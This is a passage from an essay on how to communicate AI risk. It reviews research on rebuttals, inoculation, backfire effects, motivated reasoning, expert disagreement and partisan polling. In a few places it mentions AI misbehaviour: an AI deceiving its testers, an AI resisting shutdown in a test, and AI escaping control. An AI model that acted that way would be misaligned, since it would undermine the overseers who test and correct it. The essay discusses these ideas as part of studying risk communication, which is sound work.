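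Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied a harder situation, in which someone has just attacked the science in public. In six experiments published in 2019, a total of 1,773 people heard someone argue against established science, usually about vaccines. Then an advocate for the science either replied or did not. Some replies addressed the topic, for example by explaining how safe a vaccine is. Others addressed the technique, for example by pointing out that no medicine can meet a demand for perfect safety. The damage was greatest when nobody replied. Either kind of reply reduced it, and using both together worked no better than using one.

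Replying on the topic carries over to AI risk fairly easily. Replying on the technique is riskier, because the presenter is telling the audience that the other speaker is using a trick. No medicine is perfectly safe, so it is unreasonable to demand a perfectly safe vaccine, but people who ask for more evidence before they accept a forecast of human extinction may be asking a fair question.

Correcting false scientific claims has little effect on average. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 results from 60,861 participants in a 2023 meta-analysis and found an average effect size of 0.19, with an uncertainty range of −0.06 to 0.43, so the true average may be zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the audience probably already knew both sides, and when the issue was not politically polarized. AI is less partisan than many subjects in the United States,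 which may help. But many listeners have never heard either side's arguments, and a quick "that's a myth" will probably have little effect on them.

### Can a rebuttal spread the claim it answers?

For years, experts on misinformation warned that correcting a false claim could produce a backfire effect, making people believe the claim more strongly. One source of this warning was a 2010 study in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. The proposed explanation was that the correction threatened their political views. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the same effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in 2019 that none of the corrections had backfired.

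The second source was a study of a flu-vaccine flyer that listed myths beside facts. Half an hour after reading it, people remembered many of the myths as facts and thought less of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. The proposed explanation was that repeating a myth makes it familiar, and familiar claims feel true. The study was never published, but it led many advisers to tell communicators not to repeat false claims. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes a later trial that used the same flyer and tested people after a week. Of the versions tested, the flyer produced the best results and a facts-only text the worst.

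Ecker and colleagues then tested the case most relevant to rebuttals about AI, in which people first see a false claim in its correction. In three experiments with 1,718 people, they showed some participants obscure claims, each with a large "FALSE" beside it. A week later, those participants generally did not believe the false claims more than people who had never seen them did.

A speaker therefore has little reason to fear that people will remember an objection and forget the answer. But the experiment used trivia, whereas objections to AI risk are arguments. A newcomer who hears "we can always turn it off" followed by a reply may remember both and still find the objection more convincing, which may even be reasonable if the reply was poor.

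A correction may be more likely to backfire if people distrust it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested news reports that denied things nobody had alleged, such as that a footballer had missed a match because of a failed drug test. In two experiments, people who read the denial were no more likely to suspect drugs than people who read the report without it. A third experiment used stories chosen to make readers doubt the denial, and found mixed evidence of a backfire. An AI company's unprompted announcement that its model has not escaped control may backfire in the same way.

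### Should the fact or the myth come first?

Some guides recommend stating the fact before the myth, so that the fact frames what follows. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 588 Americans read a misleading article about climate science and then a correction, which said that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People whose correction began with the myth estimated the agreement at 77 percent on average, compared with 89 percent for those whose correction began with the fact and 88 percent for those whose correction gave only the fact. The order made no clear difference to their other beliefs about the climate. In the second experiment, with 1,002 students in an online course, the order made no difference, although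 most of the students already accepted the science.

The other two experiments covered everyday myths, such as the claim that alcohol promotes sleep. When 99 people answered right after reading, every format reduced belief in the myths by about the same amount. When 197 students answered one or three weeks later, putting the myth first worked better than putting the fact first. The two clear differences in the four experiments were in opposite directions, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues reasonably conclude that the order within a correction matters little.

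In the last experiment, students who had read only myths and their corrections were less likely to believe true statements about the same topic than students who had read nothing. They may have assumed that any claim on the subject was probably another myth. This could be a side effect of the test, but a writer can easily avoid the risk by including some true claims alongside the rebuttals.

### Warning people in advance

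Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and refuting a weakened example of it before they encounter it. This is meant to help them recognize the argument later and have an answer ready. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested it on climate change in 2017. Telling Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 points. Almost all of the gain disappeared if they then saw a misleading petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, while a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

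More recent inoculation campaigns teach people to recognize manipulative techniques in general. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos teaching this as YouTube ads. Within a day of seeing a video, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying a manipulative technique. But in 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed studies of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including true news.

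Refuting one claim doesn't necessarily teach people to judge the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot them on their own.

For AI risk, the most useful part of inoculation is probably refuting in detail one specific argument that people are about to hear. A general warning that "the industry will try to fool you" could lead people to reject accurate safety reports along with misleading ones. People who doubt AI risk could issue the same warning about activists, with a similar effect.

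### When the objection is a forecast

Seth Baum's 2018 paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute applied this kind of research to superintelligence. To stop false claims from spreading, he suggested educating prominent people, damaging the reputations of those who mislead, pressuring companies, and steering journalists toward genuinely open questions. He considered legal penalties but thought them a poor fit. For false claims that people already believe, he recommended building agreement among experts and publicizing it, addressing people's motives for believing the claims, inoculation, and detailed refutation.

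Later research supports his preference for detail but not his advice to avoid saying "X is false", which came from the early work on backfire effects. He also thought that detailed refutations suited classrooms and expert debates better than television or social media, because they demand attention. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, short replies roughly halved the length of the conversation with no detectable loss. This gives some reason for optimism about television and social media, although about 590 words is still far longer than a television sound bite.

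A bigger problem is deciding what counts as misinformation. Baum's clearest example is a 2018 statement by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). A survey had counted 45 such projects. Pinker was wrong about a fact anyone could check, so the usual methods of correction apply.

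Baum's other examples involve open questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that an AI system could learn to deceive its testers before they realize it is unsafe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks that testers would catch an unsafe system before it became clever enough to deceive them. Baum argues that only one of them can be right about any given system, so the other view is misinformation, even though nobody yet knows which one it is. By that definition, one side of every open disagreement about the future is misinformation. However, Baum asks for extra caution with such claims and takes no side on them.

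The word "misinformation" doesn't suit a contested forecast, and most methods for correcting falsehoods don't work well for one. A correction replaces a myth with a known fact, but the outcome of a forecast isn't known yet. A consensus message cites the share of experts who agree as a reason to believe a claim, so it can't be used when experts are divided. Inoculation would train people to resist an argument that may turn out to be right, and damaging someone's reputation would punish them for disagreeing. The research on two-sided messages and on British politics is a better guide, because much of it concerns questions that informed people disagree about. It supports giving evidence and answering the best opposing argument, and a speaker can do both without calling the other side misinformed.

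Yampolskiy goes further than Baum and treats most skepticism about AI risk as error. In a 2021 survey, he sorts skeptics into types, including people with the wrong expertise, people who have not read the literature, people who attack a weak version of the argument, and people with a financial interest. He includes no category for an expert who has read the best arguments and still disagrees. He writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. In a second survey, from 2023, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

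Skeptics have good reason to object that Yampolskiy's 2021 survey treats expert agreement as evidence only when it favors his side. He defines denial of AI risk partly as contradicting a scientific consensus, but he answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that majorities don't decide scientific facts. He is fairer elsewhere, where he says that healthy skepticism has kept AI researchers honest about overconfident predictions. He also suggests asking scientists from outside the field to judge the evidence.

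Some of the surveys' rebuttals also fail to answer the objection. The 2023 survey calls Shermer's point about long if-then sequences incorrect because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether a long chain of steps is likely. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared early safety research to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean reply that safety researchers have published a great deal, but that doesn't show the work will be useful. Their other reply, that AI systems already operate in the world, is much better, and it has become stronger since Littman spoke in 2015 because researchers can now test capable systems directly.

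A skeptic who reads a weak answer to his own argument will probably trust the rest of the document less. Writers can reduce this risk by asking someone who holds the objection whether the summary of it is fair.

### One finding written three ways

In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become an American standard. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. A common objection to findings like this is that AI only repeats its training data. Yampolskiy's 2021 list includes a similar objection, "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans".

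An evidence-first version might read:

> In July 2026 an AI model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no damage. But security methods that people rely on every day have passed only the same kind of expert review, and AI may find weaknesses in those too.

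A rebuttal-first version might read:

> Many people wrongly say that AI can only repeat its training data. In July 2026 an AI model working with one researcher found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. If anyone had already published that weakness, HAWK would not have survived two years of expert review, so the model could not have copied the attack.

The last version gives the evidence and then refutes one objection:

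> In July 2026 an AI model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had missed it for two years, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the day after the announcement. Nobody was using HAWK yet, but people rely every day on security methods that have passed similar reviews. The model can't have copied this attack, because nobody had published it. That is evidence against the claim you may hear that AI only repeats its training data, although the model did learn its mathematics from human work and may have combined known methods in a new way.

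The rebuttal-first version is the clearest about training data but leaves out why the finding matters. A reader could accept every word, conclude that AI can produce something new, and see no danger in that. The evidence-first version covers the danger but not the objection that the model must have found the attack in an old paper. The combined version covers both in about a hundred words. In it, the writer also concedes the part of the objection that is true, and so doesn't have to defend the claim that the model invented everything from nothing.

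A stronger objection, which none of the three versions answers, is that a skilled researcher took part. On that view, the finding shows that AI made an expert more productive, but it is little evidence of what the model could do alone or with an amateur. The versions mention the researcher, so readers can think of this objection themselves. Someone could also call the finding good news, since the weakness was found before anyone depended on HAWK. A longer presentation should discuss both points.

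### Newcomers, doubters and hostile listeners

Alexander's 2016 experiment on AI risk is only a rough comparison of the formats, because the essays also differed in many other ways. His list of questions and answers did no better or worse than the other essays. The advice below therefore relies mostly on research about other subjects.

For newcomers, the research slightly favors presenting the evidence and then refuting one objection. The refutation makes the presentation a little more persuasive on average, and the studies of obscure claims suggest that mentioning the objection does little harm. Refuting it also prepares newcomers for an argument they will probably hear soon. The speaker should choose a common objection that she can answer well. If there is time for only three sentences, all three should present the evidence, because newcomers can't make much use of a rebuttal when they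 know neither the objection nor the finding it disputes.

If a doubter really thinks that AI only repeats its training data, the speaker should rebut that claim using the HAWK evidence. The work on conspiracy beliefs is the best support for this, since the successful messages addressed each person's own reasons. It helps to ask doubters for their reasons first. Someone who doubts AI risk because he thinks companies exaggerate will learn nothing useful from a rebuttal about training data, and may suspect that the speaker is avoiding his concern. For him, the most useful fact is that HAWK's designers withdrew it. They had strong reason to defend their own work, and they did not work for the company announcing the result.

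The evidence is thinnest for hostile listeners. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people changed their minds about as much when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them, and those with little trust in AI still moved by more than 10 points. But these were paid volunteers who stayed for the whole conversation. People who had found earlier counterarguments weak also moved less, and the experiments by Prike and colleagues don't rule out that a distrusted correction backfires. The evidence-first version is probably the safest opening, because it doesn't accuse the listener of believing anything. The speaker can then answer objections as they come up. In a public exchange, the speaker should answer even an opponent who will never be persuaded, because Schmid and Betsch found that the audience was worst off when nobody replied.

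## Do people reject the evidence because they do not want it to be true?

Some people follow the whole case for AI risk and still reject it. Speakers who are sure of the danger often say that such listeners don't want to believe it. Skeptics say, for example, that worried people enjoy feeling important or make a living from alarm. Each side accuses the other of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome instead of by how well it supports that conclusion.

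Much of the later research builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is wanting the right answer whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is wanting a particular answer. She proposed that people's goals affect what they remember and which rules they apply when reasoning. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall her past successes more easily than her failures. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different answer.

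Kunda also thought that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often have to accept things they dislike when the evidence is strong. If that is right, motivated reasoning should affect beliefs most when evidence is ambiguous, as predictive evidence about AI usually is. A programmer who fears for her job can't easily deny that AI writes working code, but she can find plenty of reasons to doubt a forecast about 2035.

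About a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, though hardly anyone wants that to happen. This suggests that people don't simply believe what they wish were true, so the more serious theories of motivated reasoning concern other wishes, especially the wish to belong.

### Loyalty to a group

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that people often form beliefs that protect their standing in a group with shared values. This happens when a position on a factual question has become a sign of membership in the group. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over an opinion her group rejects. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a page from Kahan's research group, concludes that siding with one's group is rational for each individual, and that people who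 are good at technical reasoning do it more skillfully. Kahan's group found the widest divisions over climate change among people who understood science best. Later research on a broader range of scientific controversies found little disagreement between the parties on most of them, and only weak evidence that loyalty shaped people's reasoning.

In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and two colleagues showed people the credentials of eminent scientists and asked whether each was an expert on a risk such as global warming. They told half the participants that the scientist considered the risk high and the other half that he considered it low. People were much more likely to call him an expert when he agreed with the view most common in their own cultural group. If worry about AI became part of one party's identity, members of the other party might give much less weight to a famous computer scientist's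 warning.

### How a reasonable listener can stay unmoved

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, where a 10 percent chance is 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some AI danger is real, and then a company warns of it. She thinks the company would be 80 percent likely to issue this warning if the danger were real and 20 percent likely if it weren't. The ratio is 4, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent.

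Her neighbor also starts at 10 percent but thinks the company would probably issue the warning anyway, to get attention. He puts the chances at 0.8 and 0.6. The ratio is only 1.33, so he moves to about 13 percent.

| Listener | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the warning | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Thinks the company would probably warn anyway | 10% | 1.33 | 13% |
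| Trusts the warning but starts out very doubtful | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| Trusts the warning and starts out worried | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| Had already taken this warning into account | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Thinks a company would hide a real danger (0.3 against 0.6) | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

None of these people wants one answer to be true more than the other. The very doubtful listener and the worried one give the warning the same weight, but the gap between them grows from 49 points to 76. Even the listener who becomes less worried after a warning has followed the rule correctly, given what he believes about companies.

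Unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk can look like stubbornness, as can different starting beliefs and distrust of the source. Suppose a speaker reports that an AI system resisted shutdown in a test. A listener who knows the argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal will see the result as something the argument predicted. A listener who has never heard the argument may think the result was a glitch, about as likely in a safe system as in a dangerous one, and so have no reason to change her mind.

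Motivated reasoning would affect the likelihood ratio a person assigns to the evidence. Kahan points out that Bayes' rule specifies how to use that ratio but not how to choose it. The neighbor would give the same survey answer whether he chose 0.6 because he has watched companies exaggerate or because he works in the industry and 0.6 lets him stop worrying.

### Can experiments tell the difference?

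Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as ordinary inference from different prior beliefs. In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change, writing that most studies can't distinguish people who are defending a conclusion from people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

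Kahan uses six imaginary people who read the same climate study to show how badly a simple study of people's responses to evidence can mislead. All six agree that the climate study's findings are three times as probable if humans are causing the warming as if they aren't. Two of the three Republicans have already read the study, so their views don't change, and the third goes from 1 percent confident that humans are the cause to only 3 percent. The three Democrats are new to it, and all become noticeably more confident. The gap between the parties' averages widens from 38 percentage points to about 55, although nobody has treated the evidence unfairly.

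In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft of a book based on 23 survey experiments, Coppock (2021) tested how people respond to randomly assigned arguments. Opposed groups usually moved in the same direction by about the same small amount. For instance, an argument for immigration made both opponents and supporters of immigration a little more favorable to it. Coppock also revisits a famous 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both said they had become surer of their views after reading mixed evidence. Andrew Guess and Coppock reran that study with 682 people recruited online, varying which evidence they saw, and both camps moved toward the evidence.

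This is good news for anyone presenting evidence to doubters, and it fits the repeated failure to find backfire effects. But when groups move in parallel, the gap between them stays the same. Coppock's claim also covers only arguments and information. He treats cues about which side one's own group is on separately, and those cues may be what pushed the groups apart.

A better test keeps people's information the same and changes what they have at stake. In an experiment that Kahan describes, some participants read about geoengineering, which might cool the planet without limits on emissions, and others read about emission limits. They then judged evidence of global warming. Free-market supporters who had read about geoengineering found the evidence stronger than those who had read about emission limits, while people suspicious of markets found it weaker after reading about geoengineering.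 Everyone judged the same evidence, so differing views about its quality can't easily explain the result. A similar experiment on AI could give everyone the same test result and then propose either government licensing or voluntary standards as the response.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people received information. They showed Americans real ballot proposals, together with reasons for or against them and the names of politicians from one party or the other who had taken a side. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should end up with the same belief whichever fact she learns first, but if party loyalty distorts how she reads the reasons, an endorsement should matter more when it comes first. Endorsements from people's own party had more than twice the influence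 of a favorable reason, but the order made no difference, as one would expect if people were treating their party as a useful guide.

The second experiment had a different result. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent, so knowing which side they would argue seems to have changed how they read the information.

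Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, though they call this speculative. If they are right, campaigners on either side of the AI risk debate may be more prone to it than the public they address.

### When the warning comes from the company

Distrust of evidence about AI risk needs separate discussion because so much of that evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Investors can take a warning that a product is dangerously capable as a sign that it is capable. The warning may also help a large company win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People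 who remember this have a reason to assign 0.6.

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all saying that AI development should be paced, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). This is somewhat better evidence than a dramatic product announcement, since a real slowdown would cost these companies money. But they lose little money by asking everyone to slow down until somebody agrees. A company that gave up sales because of a danger, without waiting for its rivals, would be much harder to accuse of marketing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll in which people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. That view can make a listener both more worried about AI and less impressed by the companies' warnings.

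How someone treats a company's reassurances is a fairly simple check on whether distrust is his real reason for rejecting its warnings. A company has an obvious interest in saying that its products are safe, so a listener who ignores its warnings as self-serving should give little weight to its reassurances too. If he quotes the reassurances, he has some reason other than distrust for ignoring the warnings. Worried people can fail the same check by treating every corporate warning as an honest admission and every reassurance as public relations. This is partly defensible, since people rarely admit things that hurt them, but only when the warning actually hurts the company.

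A communicator can remedy distrust with a second source. Suppose the neighbor who moved to 13 percent then hears the same finding from an outside laboratory with nothing to sell, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. He moves to about 37 percent, assuming the laboratory ran its own test. If it only repeated the company's announcement, he should barely move.

### Why experts disagree

AI researchers depend less on what companies tell them, but they also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with professional or graduate experience in AI, whose answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They agreed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced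 AI as an agent that might escape control, and they expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation.

Many respondents did not know the main arguments. Instrumental convergence is the general idea behind the argument about resisting shutdown, but only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew such concepts were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

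Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Field's survey supports this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in the subject were probably more willing to respond.

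Field also had participants read a short passage, either a case for taking AI risk seriously or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages clearly changed people's views. Field thinks people may have been defensive. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, only 87 people reached this part of the study, and some gave specific reasons for disagreeing. One objected that the author had extended a trend line without asking where it might level off. A defender of the passage could answer that objection, whether or not it is right.

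The two clusters also overlap more than one would expect from their labels. In the sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. A speaker who treats those people as deniers will misjudge what they need to hear.

Much longer exposure to the arguments has not produced agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes and then spent months trying to persuade one another. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI specialists and 0.38 percent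 among the superforecasters.

The institute then ran a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics read, talked and proposed questions whose answers might change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians for a range of very bad outcomes of about 40 percent in the worried group and 30 percent among the skeptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast the world can change.

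The results don't rule out motivated reasoning on both sides. But these people had volunteered for weeks of criticism, and many had already heard the main arguments, so they had little left to learn from hearing them again. New facts should change their views more. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-range questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Even so, forecasters who did better on the short-range questions did not hold systematically different views about extinction, so the record has not settled which group to trust on that.

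### Has AI risk become a party issue?

If group loyalty is driving views of AI risk in the United States, the parties should be dividing on the issue, and to some extent they are. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The parties were level by 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned. Nearly all the recent change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

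Other polls from 2026 also find Democrats more worried, but the size of the gap varies widely. They include the polls in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). Politico's poll, which The Blaze reported, grouped people by their 2024 vote instead of by party.

| Survey, 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
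|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Politico, September, in The Blaze | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Labow, for AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

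CBS News nevertheless reported that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that expecting AI to take jobs was one thing that set the pessimists apart. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from the end of February 2026, 63 percent of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters. The question differs from the ones asked in the autumn, so this result doesn't prove that conservatives changed their minds, but it makes it hard to argue that something in conservative values is incompatible with the idea.

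Party leaders are a more likely cause of the division. President Trump opposes slowing AI development for fear that China will gain an advantage, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. People at the ends of the spectrum tend to follow politics closely and would notice these positions. But taking a cue from a trusted politician isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, as Little and Nunnari found with ballot proposals. Democrats and Republicans also see different news, and some people may have changed party. The polls show that views have begun to line up with party, but they can't establish the cause.

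Labow reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The parties differ more on remedies. The Blaze reports that 58 percent of people on the left and 44 percent on the right wanted a pause in the Politico poll. A speaker addressing a mixed audience can present evidence of the danger without tying it to one party's preferred response. This is worthwhile even with people who have no opinion yet. Kahan cites experiments in which people who knew little about nanotechnology divided along cultural lines once they received information about it.

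### Doubt and alarm as political tools

Some public doubt is insincere. In 2018 Seth Baum considered whether people might use skepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, voicing doubt for some purpose other than better understanding. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. He found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, because earlier waves of excitement had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, and some executives may have wanted to avoid regulation.

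Baum expected such skepticism to be effective if it emerged, because the people best qualified to settle the question often build the technology themselves, the uncertainty is unusually hard to resolve, and some of the companies run the platforms where people get their news. He also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible. So far the comparison with tobacco fits poorly. Cigarette makers denied a danger that outside scientists warned about, whereas several heads of AI companies are giving the warnings themselves and the president is calling those warnings a hoax.

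Baum's definition depends on motives, which outsiders can rarely see. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, but there is no comparable record for most people who doubt AI risk. Baum thought much of the skepticism was honest, and he acknowledged that it might be correct.

People can also have motives for believing that AI is dangerous. A safety researcher whose salary comes from worried donors has a reason to believe it, just as an engineer whose shares depend on rapid development has a reason to think that development is safe. Authors sell more copies of frightening books than of reassuring ones. Someone whose friends all expect catastrophe may lose standing by doubting it, as may someone at a startup who brings it up. It is also flattering to be among the few who saw the danger coming, or the few who stayed calm. These incentives are good reasons to check a person's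 claims with extra care, but they don't show that the claims are false.

Accusing an opponent of motivated reasoning usually makes a debate worse. He can't prove his motives, so his easiest reply is to make the same accusation. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin reported that people tend to see those who disagree with them as biased, and that seeing an opponent as biased makes them favor conflict over cooperation. Field writes that the online argument over AI has produced tribal labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

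A speaker who makes this accusation can also overlook what she could do about the disagreement. If the listener distrusts companies, the speaker can find an independent test. If he doesn't know an argument, she can explain it. If he starts from a very low estimate, she can ask what he bases it on. A useful question for either side is "What would you expect to see by now if you were wrong?" Someone who can't name anything may be defending a conclusion, or may never have thought about it.

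### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers tested the following remedies on other subjects, so their effect on views of AI risk is uncertain.

The best-supported approach is probably to use an unexpected messenger. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false claim that President Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A correction from a Republican politician, who had reason to attack the law, worked better than one from a Democrat or a neutral source, regardless of the reader's party. Bayes' rule explains why, since a Republican would be unlikely to defend the law on this point if the claim were true. For AI risk, an investor in AI who says a danger is real is an unexpected messenger, and so is a well-known safety advocate who says one is exaggerated. The same reasoning would not apply to a celebrity paid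 to read a script.

Appeals to shared values have a more mixed record. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more favorable to environmental protection after reading about pollution as contamination of something pure, a theme that appeals to many conservatives. But moral appeals did comparatively poorly in the large British study of persuasion by AI. Such appeals may help people see why a danger matters, but they don't provide evidence that the danger exists.

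Affirming listeners' identity means helping them feel secure about themselves before they see unwelcome evidence. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues published in 2000, people who first wrote about a value important to them found evidence against their own view of the death penalty more convincing. Later results are weaker. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2019 that affirmation had inconsistent effects on false political beliefs, while showing people the correct figures in a chart reduced those beliefs more reliably. A chart is therefore the better choice for a speaker with limited time.

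The geoengineering experiment suggests another approach: mentioning a response to the danger that the audience can accept. This is fair if the response might work. But if the speaker thinks only strict regulation would help, offering a business audience something gentler would make the evidence easier to accept by misleading them about what it implies.

Giving people a reason to be accurate can also help. In research that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. This happened only when they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves, and it didn't prevent errors they didn't know how to avoid. Someone running a discussion of AI risk could say at the start that everyone will have to explain how they reached their estimate. She should not assign sides, since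 people in Little and Nunnari's experiment read the evidence differently once they knew which side they had to argue.

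## How can evidence about something that has not happened be conveyed?

Even listeners who only want the right answer will find a forecast of AI catastrophe hard to judge. Evidence about smoking was easier to judge. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked tens of thousands of British doctors how much they smoked, and later counted who died of lung cancer. Thermometer records likewise show that the world has warmed by more than 1 degree Celsius since the late nineteenth century. The evidence in both cases is settled, so a speaker can report what happened and how many experts accept it.

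A speaker who warns of an AI catastrophe has no past cases to count. Experts disagree, and the chain of events she describes depends on systems that nobody has built. Climate scientists make predictions too, but theirs rest on well-tested physics and have a track record, which forecasts of human extinction cannot have. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections of warming with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

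The absence of an AI disaster so far doesn't prove that AI is safe. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that those successes had made engineers too ready to neglect warnings. Still, a clean record should reassure people a little, because it is what they would see if AI were safe, but it should reassure them less each time the systems change.

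### Are the probabilities worth anything?

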